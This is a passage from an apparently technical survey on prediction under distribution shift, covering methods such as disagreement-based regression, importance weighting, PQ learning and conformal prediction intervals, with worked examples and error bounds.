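This can happen with linear rules when a few training inputs lie far from the rest. Suppose the output is always 1, the rules have the form wx, and the input is 1 in 99% of training cases and 10 in the rest. Least squares gives a slope of 0.55, which predicts 5.5 at the rare input. If the test population contains only that input, C is 100 and the squared error is 20. A slope of 0.18 is off by about 0.82 at both inputs, a squared error of 0.67, so least squares has about 30 times the error of another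 rule in the same working model.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), which deals with choosing which inputs to label, analyses such losses with an identity. If f̄ is the nearly correct rule and f the fitted one, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(f-f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}_Q[(\bar f-f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}_Q[(f-\bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[(\bar f-f^*)(f-\bar f)].$$

The last term can be positive or negative. In the running example, f̄ is x − 1/8 and f is 1/24 lower everywhere. On [0.9,1], both lines are too low, so lowering the line increases the error, and the three terms are 0.0068, 0.0017 and 0.0065. On [0,1], x − 1/8 is too high on average, so the last term is −0.0035 and the fitted line f has the smaller error.

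### Disagreement-based regression

The lopsided rule has lower error in training than the steady rule because its many small advantages, of 0.0025 each, outweigh its large errors on 1% of the inputs. Amortila and colleagues' method, disagreement-based regression, fixes this by ignoring inputs where two rules nearly agree. It needs a threshold τ, ideally 3ε, and works as follows.

1. For each pair of rules f and g in the working model, keep only the training records where their predictions differ by at least τ.
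2. On those records, add up the squared errors of f minus those of g, and divide by n.
3. For each f, find the rival g that makes this difference largest.
4. Return the f whose worst comparison is the most favourable.

As a formula, the method returns

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in F}\,\max_{g\in F}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\,\big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\big].$$

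With τ = 0.15, the method compares the steady and lopsided rules only on inputs in [0, 0.01], where they differ by 0.44. The filter removes all other inputs because the rules differ there by only 0.05. The lopsided rule loses the comparison by about 0.0024, and the steady rule loses no comparison, so with enough data the method returns the steady rule.

For the proof, let f̄ be a rule within ε of f* everywhere. Wherever another rule f differs from f̄ by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε from f*, while f̄ is at most ε from it. So f̄ has the lower expected squared error on every record that the filter keeps, and its error is never the higher of the two in a population comparison.

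The second step shows that the comparisons computed from the sample are close to their population values. For a finite list of rules, this follows from a standard inequality for averages. The inequality is especially tight here because the comparisons vary little when their expected value is small.

Finally, f̄ never does worse than another rule in the population comparisons, so its worst comparison in the sample is close to zero. The returned rule f̂ has a worst comparison at least as favourable, and f̄ is one of the rules it is compared with, so f̂ can't do much worse than f̄ in that comparison. Wherever f̂ is off by at least 4ε, it differs from f̄ by at least 3ε, so the filter keeps all of these inputs, and their contribution to the training error must shrink as n grows. The error bound after a shift multiplies only this contribution by C, because the squared error at all other inputs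 is below 16ε² whatever the shift.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(\hat f-f^*)^2] \;\le\; 17\varepsilon^2 + C\,\frac{160\log(2|F|/\delta)}{3n},$$

where |F| is the number of rules. For C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the first term is 0.0425, compared with 0.25 for least squares in the worst case.

The method also helps in the example with rules wx, C = 100 and outputs always equal to 1. Given enough data and a fine grid of slopes, it returns a slope between about −0.02 and 0.22, whose error at the rare input is at most 1.5 instead of 20. The method makes no difference in the running example. The threshold there is 3/8, and the lines x − 1/6 and x − 1/8 differ by only 1/24, so neither loses to the other.

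### What the better guarantee costs

Because of the factor 17, the proved advantage starts only when C exceeds 17. Below that, least squares has the better guarantee, since its limiting error is at most Cε². Setting τ to 2ε lowers the factor to 10, but the remaining term then falls like C/√n instead of C/n. Amortila and colleagues don't know the best possible factor.

The guarantee is also useful only with a lot of data. With 1,000 rules, C = 100, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the second term is about 56,500/n. The whole bound falls below 0.25 at roughly 270,000 records, and the second term shrinks to the size of the first only at 1.3 million. The method may do well with far fewer records, since the constants come from a general-purpose proof.

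The user has to know ε roughly to set τ. A version of the method avoids this by trying a series of thresholds, each double the last. For each threshold, it keeps all rules whose worst comparison is close to zero. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some rule is kept at that threshold and all larger ones, and returns such a rule. The guarantee is almost the same as with the right τ.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. The filter adds and drops records as f and g change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex. Checking every pair of rules takes too long when the list is long, and Amortila and colleagues suggest no shortcut, leaving an efficient method as an open problem.

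Research on models that generate sequences one symbol at a time has since found a similar trade-off. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that training such a model to predict the next symbol can multiply the best available error by a factor proportional to the sequence length H. As in the two-rule example, a rare case can dominate the fit. A min-max method achieves a constant factor, but it takes too long to compute. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient method with a factor of order √H. It also proves that no efficient method that returns a member of the working model can improve on this order, under the unproven assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve all problems in the class NP efficiently. The theorem doesn't cover regression under covariate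 shift, but because of it I think a solution there is more likely to involve a similar trade-off than to avoid one.

Amplification also matters in offline reinforcement learning, where a method learns how to act from a log of past decisions. The inputs shift because acting differently changes which situations arise. Suppose that any candidate policy meets each situation at most C times as often as the log does. When Amortila and colleagues replaced least squares with their method in a standard algorithm, the loss from misspecification no longer grew with √C. This improves the bound tenfold when C = 100. Under a weaker condition on the log, earlier lower bounds show that methods with a realistic amount of data can't avoid the growth.

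### Using information about the test inputs

All the results so far allow an adversary to choose the test inputs. An analyst who knows something about those inputs can do much better. Importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed for this problem in 2000, multiplies each training record's squared error by the density ratio at its input. A rule's average weighted error is then an unbiased estimate of its risk under Q, so with enough data the method finds the best rule in the working model for the test population, even if the model is wrong.

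In the running example with test inputs on [0.9,1], the weight is 10 on that interval and 0 elsewhere. The weighted fit is 1.9x − 0.902, and its error is 0.0000006, about 27,000 times smaller than that of the least-squares line. The density ratio has to be known or estimated from unlabelled test inputs, and it exists only if the test inputs stay inside the training support. (The section "Can a prediction interval stay valid after an unknown shift?" uses the same weights for intervals.)

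Weighting increases variance, because a few heavily weighted records can determine the fit. In this example, the weighted line uses only a tenth of the records. If the outputs had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and there were fewer than about 275 records, ordinary least squares, despite its bias, would do better on the test inputs than the weighted line.

A common compromise is to weight each observation by the density ratio raised to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary least squares and 1 gives full weighting. If the test inputs have density 2x on [0,1], the powers 0, 1/2 and 1 give slopes of 1, 1.11 and 1.2. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* fits the model at several powers and averages the fits, using the data to choose how much each counts. If the working model is wrong, then as the sample grows the averaged fit does as well on the test population as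 the best such average. If the model is right, a growing penalty moves the average towards ordinary least squares, which is then more stable. No positive power helps when the density ratio is zero on most of the data, as in the example with [0.9,1], because those observations still get zero weight. For flexible kernel methods, *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) instead truncates large density ratios and derives rates of convergence.

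An analyst without test inputs may still be able to list the populations that could occur. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, seek the rule that minimizes the largest excess risk over such a list. If the true Q is on the list, the rule's excess risk under Q is at most the smallest achievable worst-case excess risk plus a term of order C/√n. For squared error and a convex working model, such as all straight lines, the extra term is of order C/n.

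They use excess risk because the risk itself depends on noise that no rule can remove. Suppose the output is always 0.1 in one population and a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 in another, and the only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. The prediction 0.6 has the smaller worst-case risk, 0.26 against 0.29, because the noise in the coin toss makes the second population the worst case for both predictions. But 0.6 is much too high in the first population, where its excess risk is 0.21. The prediction 0.3 has an excess risk of at most 0.03 in either population.

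Excess risk can also mislead. In another of their examples, one rule has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two populations, and a second has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third rule has no risk at all in the first population but a risk of 1 in the second. Minimising the worst excess risk selects the rule with risks 0.5 and 0.9, because it is a hair better where the excess is largest, although most users would prefer the rule with 0.4. ("How can worst-case error be computed without knowing the true relation?" deals with lists that contain every population within some distance of P.)

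The table compares four lines for the running example. For minimax regret, the list contains the uniform distributions on [0,1] and [0.9,1].

| Method | What it needs to know about Q | Line | Error on [0,1] | Error on [0.9,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | nothing | x − 0.167 | 0.0056 | 0.0151 |
| Smallest maximum error | that Q stays within [0,1] | x − 0.125 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 |
| Minimax regret | a list that contains Q | 1.13x − 0.209 | 0.0075 | 0.0020 |
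| Importance weighting | the density ratio | 1.9x − 0.902 | 0.154 | 0.0000006 |

Methods that use more information about Q have lower error on [0.9,1]. But the weighted line has by far the highest error if the test inputs are instead spread over [0,1].

With several inputs, the training records can be weighted without any information about Q. Suppose delivery time is a curved function of distance and doesn't depend on the parcel's weight, but heavy parcels in the training data mostly go far away. A linear model may then use the parcel's weight to make up for the missing curve, and it will predict badly once heavy parcels go elsewhere. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) weight the records to make the inputs uncorrelated, which weakens such accidental links. They assume that the data include every input that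 affects the output. Their theory covers the correlations between the inputs, but they rely on experiments for the correlation with the missing curve. The method doesn't apply to the running example, which has only one input.

### Abstaining where the rules disagree

If C is unbounded, test inputs can fall where there are no training data, and any method that must predict there can fail. A method that may abstain can decline to predict there. For example, the curve x² agrees on [0,1] with the curve that equals x² up to x = 1 and x² + K(x − 1)² above it, so a method that allows for both curves can predict up to x = 1 and abstain beyond it.

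In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) turn this into a guarantee for binary classifiers. They assume that the true classifier belongs to a known class and is the same in training and testing, but P and Q can be any distributions. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and returns a classifier h and the set of inputs on which to use it. They call this task PQ learning and give the following algorithm.

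1. Choose an h in the class that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of all test inputs, reject every input where they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true classifier agrees with h on all training inputs, so it is always a candidate in step 2. The algorithm therefore cannot stop while h is wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs. The rejected regions contain no training inputs, so new inputs from P rarely fall in them.

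In the earlier example, where training addresses are at 2 km and test addresses are at 8 km, the courier's two rules agree on all the training data and disagree on every test order. The algorithm rejects all test orders, which is right because it has no relevant data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier makes errors on at most a share 2ε* of test inputs, and it rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from P, where

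$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "the same day up to some distance" have d = 1. At 95% confidence, ε* is 1.1% with a million records and 9.4% with 10,000.

Rejections under Q can have no such limit, because rejecting every input is sometimes right. But if inputs are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P, the learner rejects test inputs with probability at most Λε*. For Λ = 10 and a million records, this bound is 11%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the rate √(d/n) is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, whereas errors can fall like d/n without a shift. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as much data with a shift, compared with twice as much without one.

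In an experiment on handwriting, they trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant that decides what to reject without training labels mostly rejected the capitals and was accurate on the rest. They also warn against using abstention to avoid collecting better data. For example, a face classifier that abstains mainly on dark-skinned people can do harm even if it makes few errors.

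### Rejecting a whole test population

Step 2 of the algorithm requires searching the class for the rule with the fewest errors on a given data set, which can take too long even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets a weaker requirement, under which the learner uses the unlabelled test inputs to either accept or reject the whole test population. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have test error at most ε. It must also accept with high probability when the test and training inputs have the same distribution, which rules out a learner that always rejects. Q can be any distribution, but most of the paper's efficient methods require P to be known, for example to be Gaussian.

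One of their methods compares the moments of the training and test inputs, which are averages of powers and products of the inputs. This can work in the running example because the squared error of a line against x² is a polynomial of degree four in x, so its average depends only on the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴. Suppose the test inputs take only the values 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 (rounded), with probabilities 5/18, 4/9 and 5/18. These four averages are the same as for the uniform distribution on [0,1], so the risk of x − 1/6 is still exactly 1/180. C is infinite here, because each single value has probability zero in training. For test inputs on [0.9,1], the mean is 0.95 instead of 0.5, so the check fails.

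This argument relies on the output being a polynomial. Classifiers jump from one label to the other, so Klivans and colleagues require two polynomials, one above the classifier and one below it, that are close on average under P. The learner compares the moments up to the polynomials' degree, rejects if they differ noticeably, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data.

For halfspaces, which output yes when a weighted sum of the input variables exceeds a cut-off, they also use disagreement between rules. If the training data determine the weights very precisely, the remaining possible halfspaces disagree only in a thin region around the boundary. The learner accepts if few test inputs fall in that region. By combining this test with moments, they handle all halfspaces under a Gaussian P in time of order d^(c·log(1/ε)), where d is now the number of input variables and c is a constant.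 *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) extends the approach to regions where several halfspaces overlap.

Fast learning seems to require assumptions on P. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without them, rejecting whole populations is computationally no easier than abstaining on individual inputs. For halfspaces, both tasks are at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conditions such as "near and light, or prepaid". Finding an efficient way to learn these formulas is a long-standing open problem. The difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test inputs, as the courier could by sending out trial parcels.

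### When no rule in the class is right

Both kinds of guarantee get weaker when the class doesn't contain the true classifier. Suppose the best single classifier in the class is wrong on at most a fraction η of inputs in each population. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below order √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

The same square root appears in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), whose learner also has to accept test populations that differ slightly from P. Let θ be the largest difference in the probability of any event that it must tolerate. For well-behaved P, its error is at most

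$$b_Q + \frac{b_P + m}{s} + 2s,$$

where b_P and b_Q are the errors of the best common rule in training and testing, m is the lowest training error in the class, and s is θ plus a small accuracy parameter. If all three errors are 0.1%, the bound is smallest when s is about 3.2%, and it is then 12.7%. A tiny amount of misspecification thus makes the guarantee much weaker, although the actual error may be far lower.

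A learner that accepts only when it detects no shift can do better. Let λ be the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error of order λ is unavoidable. The standard guarantee is λ plus the lowest training error, plus a small term ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the middle term by changing what the learner aims for. The classifier h should satisfy, for every rule f in the class,

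$$\Pr_Q[h(X)\ne f(X)] \;\le\; \Pr_P[Y\ne f(X)] + \varepsilon.$$

This means that h may disagree with a rule on the test inputs only about as often as that rule is wrong in training, which the learner can check without test labels. The rule f has the smallest sum of training and test errors, and λ is that sum. Whenever h is wrong on a test input, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too. The test error of h is therefore at most the training error of f plus its test error plus ε, which is λ + ε. If λ is 12% and the lowest training error is 5%, the guarantee improves from 17% to 12%, ignoring ε.

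Stavropoulos also proves that algorithms using the data only through approximate averages, which are a large group, need time of order at least d^(c/ε) to meet this target for halfspaces under a Gaussian P. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about computation, but it doesn't rule out faster algorithms of other kinds.

The remaining term λ depends on the test labels, so the learner can't compute it. In the earlier long-road example, the even side gets its parcels a day later than the odd side, and every rule is a cut-off. The classifier "always the same day" is perfect in training and meets the condition above almost exactly. The learner accepts, and every test prediction is wrong. The guarantee still holds because λ is 1, but the firm can't discover that from its data.

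## Can a prediction interval stay valid after an unknown shift?

A prediction interval can keep its nominal coverage after a shift if the analyst knows how the inputs changed, can bound the size of the change, or keeps receiving outputs from the test population. Without this information, a method can guarantee coverage after every possible shift only by returning intervals too wide to use. The methods below all build on conformal prediction, which requires no assumptions about f*, so they differ mainly in their assumptions about the shift.

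### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For a tolerable error rate α, it works as follows.

1. Fit a prediction rule ĝ on one part of the training data.
2. On the remaining n records, the calibration data, compute the residuals R_i = |Y_i − ĝ(X_i)|.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest residual, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If k is larger than n, let q be infinite.
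4. For a new input x, return the interval from ĝ(x) − q to ĝ(x) + q.

With 99 calibration records and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest residual. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine records.

To prove the coverage guarantee, suppose the calibration records and the test record are exchangeable. The analyst chose ĝ without looking at any of them, so their n + 1 residuals are also exchangeable, and the test residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (breaking ties at random). The interval contains the true output whenever this rank is at most k. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If there are no ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

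The proof doesn't require ĝ to be accurate. In the running example with plenty of calibration data, the 90% interval has a half-width of 0.119 around the line x − 1/6, 0.477 around the constant 1/3, and 99.99 around a rule that always predicts 100. All three intervals have 90% coverage, and the working model affects only the width.

Splitting the data leaves fewer records for fitting ĝ. Full conformal prediction avoids this by refitting ĝ for every candidate output, which usually takes far more computation. The jackknife+ is a compromise that refits ĝ once for each record, leaving that record out, but its guaranteed coverage is only 1 − 2α.

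### Average coverage and coverage at one input

The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over inputs. In the running example, the interval around the line contains the true output for every input between 0.05 and 0.95 and for no others, so coverage at any single input is either 100% or 0%.

Ideally, a prediction interval would contain the true output 90% of the time at every input. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, cite earlier proofs that no distribution-free method can guarantee this with useful prediction sets when the inputs are continuous. A finite sample almost never contains the exact input being predicted, so the outputs in a tiny region around it could be anything.

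Coverage is also an average over calibration samples. With 100 calibration records and continuous residuals, the interval's coverage varies from one calibration sample to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

### How much coverage a shift can destroy

The largest residual of the line x − 1/6 on [0,1] is 1/6, and every residual on [1,2] is at least that large. The 90% interval therefore misses every output after the shift. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% doesn't help, because no calibration residual exceeds 1/6.

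If the test inputs stay inside the training support, the density ratio bound C limits the damage. Let w(x) be the density ratio at input x. Under covariate shift,

$$\Pr_Q(\text{miss}) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{miss}\}\big] \le C\,\Pr_P(\text{miss}) \le C\alpha.$$

For C = 2, a 90% interval still covers at least 80% of test outputs. This bound cannot be improved in general. The interval in the running example misses exactly the outer tenth of the inputs, so if the test inputs are spread evenly over that tenth, C is 10 and coverage is zero. But if the test inputs have density 2x, C is 2 and coverage stays at 90%, because misses near 0 become rarer by as much as misses near 1 become more common.

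An analyst who trusts a bound C on the density ratio can calibrate at error rate α/C instead of α. For C = 10 and a 90% target, this means using the ordinary 99% interval, which needs at least 99 calibration records to be finite. If errors are normally distributed, the 99% interval is 57% wider than the 90% interval, and with heavier tails the difference can be much larger. The argument also works when the input-output relation changes, if C bounds the joint density ratio of inputs and outputs.

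### Weighting by a known density ratio

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* gives a more precise correction for an analyst who knows the whole function w. The half-width at a test input x is the smallest q for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The term w(x) is the weight of the test record, whose unknown residual the method treats as infinite. If all weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The method works because, if we saw all n + 1 records without knowing which was the test record, the probability that a given record was the test record would be proportional to its density ratio. The test residual therefore behaves like a draw from the n + 1 residuals with these probabilities.

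In the running example with test inputs on [0.9,1], the ordinary interval covers 50% of test outputs, while the weighted interval has a half-width of 0.157 and covers 90%. The weighted interval uses only calibration records from [0.9,1], and it is infinite when there are fewer than nine of them. With 100 calibration records in total, this happens about a third of the time. For test inputs on [1,2], the method doesn't apply because the density ratio does not exist.

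The paper tests the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, a random half of the data was used for training and calibration, and the other half for testing. Resampling the test half with probabilities that depended exponentially on two of the inputs created the shift. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outputs without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

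The weights reduce the effective sample size, as they do in weighted least squares, so coverage varied more from trial to trial. A common formula for this size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. With no shift and that many calibration records, the coverage of ordinary intervals varied about as much as that of the weighted ones.

Pournaderi and Xiang bound this variation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the weighted interval misses at most a share

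$$\alpha + \Big(\sqrt{2C\ln(4/\delta)} + 2c\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

of test outputs, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. With 10,000 calibration records and 95% confidence, the part without c is about 6 percentage points for C = 2 and 30 for C = 10. Average coverage can thus be exactly right even though the bound allows a particular interval to fall well short.

### When the density ratio is unknown

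The density ratio usually has to be estimated from unlabelled test inputs. In the airfoil experiment, the weights were the estimated odds from a classifier trained to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. Coverage was 91.0% both with logistic regression, which happened to have the right form here, and with random forests.

No useful finite-sample guarantee can cover this estimation step for every covariate shift. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, consider methods whose prediction sets are guaranteed, with, say, 95% confidence, to miss at most 10% of test outputs. If this guarantee holds for every continuous distribution with an unknown covariate shift, the set must include almost any given output with probability at least 85%. For the courier, the set for most addresses would have to include a delivery time of three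 years.

The earlier example of odd and even house numbers helps explain this result. Covariate shift held there only because no address occurred in both populations, and the test outputs could be anything. With continuous inputs, one can divide the input range into so many thin strips that a sample rarely contains two records from the same strip, and let most strips belong almost entirely to one population. The sample then looks just like one drawn from two populations with different relations. A method that is valid for every covariate shift must therefore also be valid when the relation changes arbitrarily.

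A known limit on C excludes these constructions, so calibrating at α/C still gives a valid finite interval. Qiu and colleagues instead give up the finite-sample guarantee. Their PredSet-1Step method estimates the density ratio and the probability of a miss at each input, and combines them so that errors in one estimate matter less when the other is accurate. The confidence level typically approaches its target at a rate that depends on the errors in both estimates. Even if each error is of order 1/√n, the shortfall in confidence shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

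They apply the method to HIV risk in a South African cohort, training on data from urban and rural communities and testing on data from communities on the edges of towns. The distribution of HIV prevalence differed greatly between the training and test communities, while the relation between inputs and outcomes looked similar. They report that coverage reached the intended level.

### Protection against every nearby distribution

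Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, don't assume covariate shift, which they consider no more plausible in practice than other shifts when some causes go unrecorded. The analyst chooses a radius ρ, and the method protects against every test distribution within that distance of P. One of the distances they allow is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2\Big],$$

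where dQ/dP is the density ratio of inputs and outputs together. If a set has coverage β under P, its coverage under any Q within this distance is at least

$$g_\rho(\beta) = \beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)},$$

or zero if this is negative. For ρ = 0.1, an ordinary 90% interval could fall to 77%. To guarantee 90%, the analyst finds the β with g_ρ(β) = 0.9, which is 97.3%, and builds an ordinary interval at that level. A small correction makes the guarantee exact for a finite calibration sample. If the true distance turns out to be 0.2, coverage is still at least 87%.

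The distance has to be small only for the distribution of residuals, because a shift that doesn't change this distribution doesn't affect coverage. Choosing ρ is difficult. Cauchois and colleagues suggest looking for large regions of the calibration inputs where the prediction set has the lowest coverage, and choosing ρ so that coverage reaches its target there too. They call this procedure heuristic because future shifts may not resemble the variation in the current data.

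The table compares the methods so far on the running example, with test inputs on [0.9,1] and plenty of calibration data. Here C is 10 and the distance is 4.5.

| Interval around x − 1/6 | What the analyst must know | Half-width | Coverage on [0.9,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 90% | that there is no shift | 0.119 | 50% |
| Weighted 90% | the density ratio | 0.157 | 90% |
| Ordinary 99% | that C is at most 10 | 0.162 | 95% |
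| Ordinary 99.9% | that the distance is at most 4.5 | 0.166 | 99.5% |

The last three widths are close together only because no residual on [0,1] exceeds 1/6. With normal errors, ordinary 90%, 99% and 99.9% intervals have half-widths of about 1.6, 2.6 and 3.3 standard deviations.

### Discounting old records

If the distribution drifts, recent records resemble the next case more closely than old ones do. Barber and colleagues let the analyst give each calibration record a weight a_i between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. The half-width is then the smallest q for which the records with residuals up to q carry a share 1 − α of the total weight, where the test record counts with weight 1 and an infinite residual. For any joint distribution of the data, coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most

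$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n a_i}.$$

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and the distribution of the sequence after swapping record i with the test record. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the records are independent, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of record i and the test record.

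Suppose the courier's deliveries are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.0002 in total variation from one delivery to the next. With equal weights on the last 5,000 deliveries, the bound on the loss of coverage is 100 percentage points, which is useless. If the weight instead falls by 1% for each step into the past, the bound is 4 points, but the effective sample is smaller. These weights add up to only 99, so the interval depends mostly on the last few hundred deliveries, and an interval with more than 99% coverage would be infinitely wide.

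Unlike density ratios, these weights can be chosen without knowing the shift. If there was no shift, coverage is still at least 1 − α, which weights based on a wrong density ratio don't guarantee. But the bound is informative only if the heavily weighted records come from nearly the same distribution as the test record.

A stronger version of the result measures the distances between residuals instead of whole records. In the running example with test density 2x, the input distributions are 0.25 apart, but the residuals have the same distribution as before, so the bound on the loss of coverage is zero. When the test inputs lie in [1,2], the distance is 1 even for residuals. Barber and colleagues tried the method on records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% coverage target for a long stretch of time, while weighted ones stayed close to it.

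### Correcting the level from feedback

Suppose the courier learns each delivery time before quoting the next interval. Gibbs and Candès use this feedback in a method called adaptive conformal inference. It tolerates fewer errors after a miss and slightly more after a success. Let e_t be 1 if the interval in round t misses and 0 otherwise. The error rate used in the next round is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

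where γ is a step size such as 0.01.

If α_t is 0 or less, the method returns the whole line and can't miss. If α_t is 1 or more, it returns the empty set and must miss. In both cases the next update pushes α_t back, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds then gives

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t - \alpha\Big| = \frac{|\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

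With γ = 0.01, the share of intervals that miss the true value over 10,000 rounds is within about 1 percentage point of its target on every sequence, however the distribution shifts. Like a regret bound, this guarantee allows a run of failures just after a shift.

The method doesn't guarantee useful intervals either. Suppose the inputs in the running example move from [0,1] to [1,2], but the firm keeps the old fitted line and the old calibration records. With γ = 0.01, the method misses about a dozen times in a row until α_t falls below zero. From then on, it returns the whole real line about nine times for every finite interval. Every finite interval misses, but the whole real line always contains the outcome, so long-run coverage still meets the 90% guarantee.

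A much simpler rule achieves the same without looking at the data. It returns the whole real line in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) gives a random version, which returns the whole real line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, and so has exact coverage for every distribution and at every input. To get useful widths as well, the courier in the running example can add new records to the calibration set and refit the line. Once the refitted line is close to 3x − 13/6, the 90% half-width is 0.119 again.

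### Outcomes that nobody records

Feedback is not always possible. An individual treatment effect, for example, is the difference between a person's outcome with a treatment and without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers commonly assume that the recorded inputs account for any link between who gets the treatment and how people would fare, and that everyone has some chance of either option. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) proves that if a method has valid coverage in every population that meets these assumptions, the expected length of its prediction sets grows without bound as the sample grows. With a continuous input, the sets must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − α in the limit.

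The proof uses a thin-strip construction like the one that makes an unknown covariate shift hard to handle. It then fills in every missing outcome so that each person's effect equals a chosen number, such as 1,000, without changing any recorded value.

When the analyst knows each person's chance of treatment, as in a randomised trial, weighted conformal prediction gives a valid interval for the outcome with treatment and another for the outcome without it. Subtracting one interval from the other gives a valid interval for the effect. If the two outcomes are independent and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact 90% interval for the effect is ±2.33. Combining two 95% intervals gives ±3.92, which is wider but still valid however the two outcomes depend on each other.

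Lei and Candès also proposed a shorter interval but gave no guarantee for it. Their method first computes intervals for people in the study, who have one known outcome, then transfers them to new people, for whom neither outcome is known. In this example the interval is ±1.645, and Tao and colleagues calculate that its coverage is only 75.5%, no matter how large the study is.

Tao and colleagues also propose a method that randomly pairs residuals from treated and untreated people. It requires the errors to be independent of the inputs, and the two outcomes to be independent of each other given the inputs. In simulations, the method reached its target coverage in all four designs with independent errors, but fell short when the two outcomes' errors had a correlation of −0.5. That correlation can't be estimated from data without further assumptions, because both outcomes are never observed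 for the same person. In a harder simulation, where the chance of treatment alternated between high and low across a fine checkerboard of inputs, all the methods they compared fell below their target coverage, including those that had been too cautious before.

Missing survey answers pose a similar problem. Wages are recorded only for people with jobs, and those without jobs might earn less than employed people of the same age and schooling. The employed are then the training population, everyone is the test population, and the relation differs between the two. Lee and colleagues use an instrument that may affect whether the outcome is recorded but is independent of the outcome given the inputs. An example is the interviewer assigned to each household. They define the identification index as

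$$\Gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_z \Pr(\text{outcome recorded} \mid Y,\, Z=z,\, X)\Big],$$

where Z is the instrument. If Γ is below 1 − α, every method with valid coverage has infinite expected width, even with unlimited data. If Γ is above 1 − α, a finite width is possible.

Suppose one interviewer gets answers from 95% of high earners and 40% of low earners, and another does the reverse. If half the people are high earners and each interviewer sees half of each group, only 67.5% of people answer. But for each group, one of the interviewers learns 95% of the wages, so Γ is 95%. The other 5% of wages could lie anywhere, so a finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage but not 96%.

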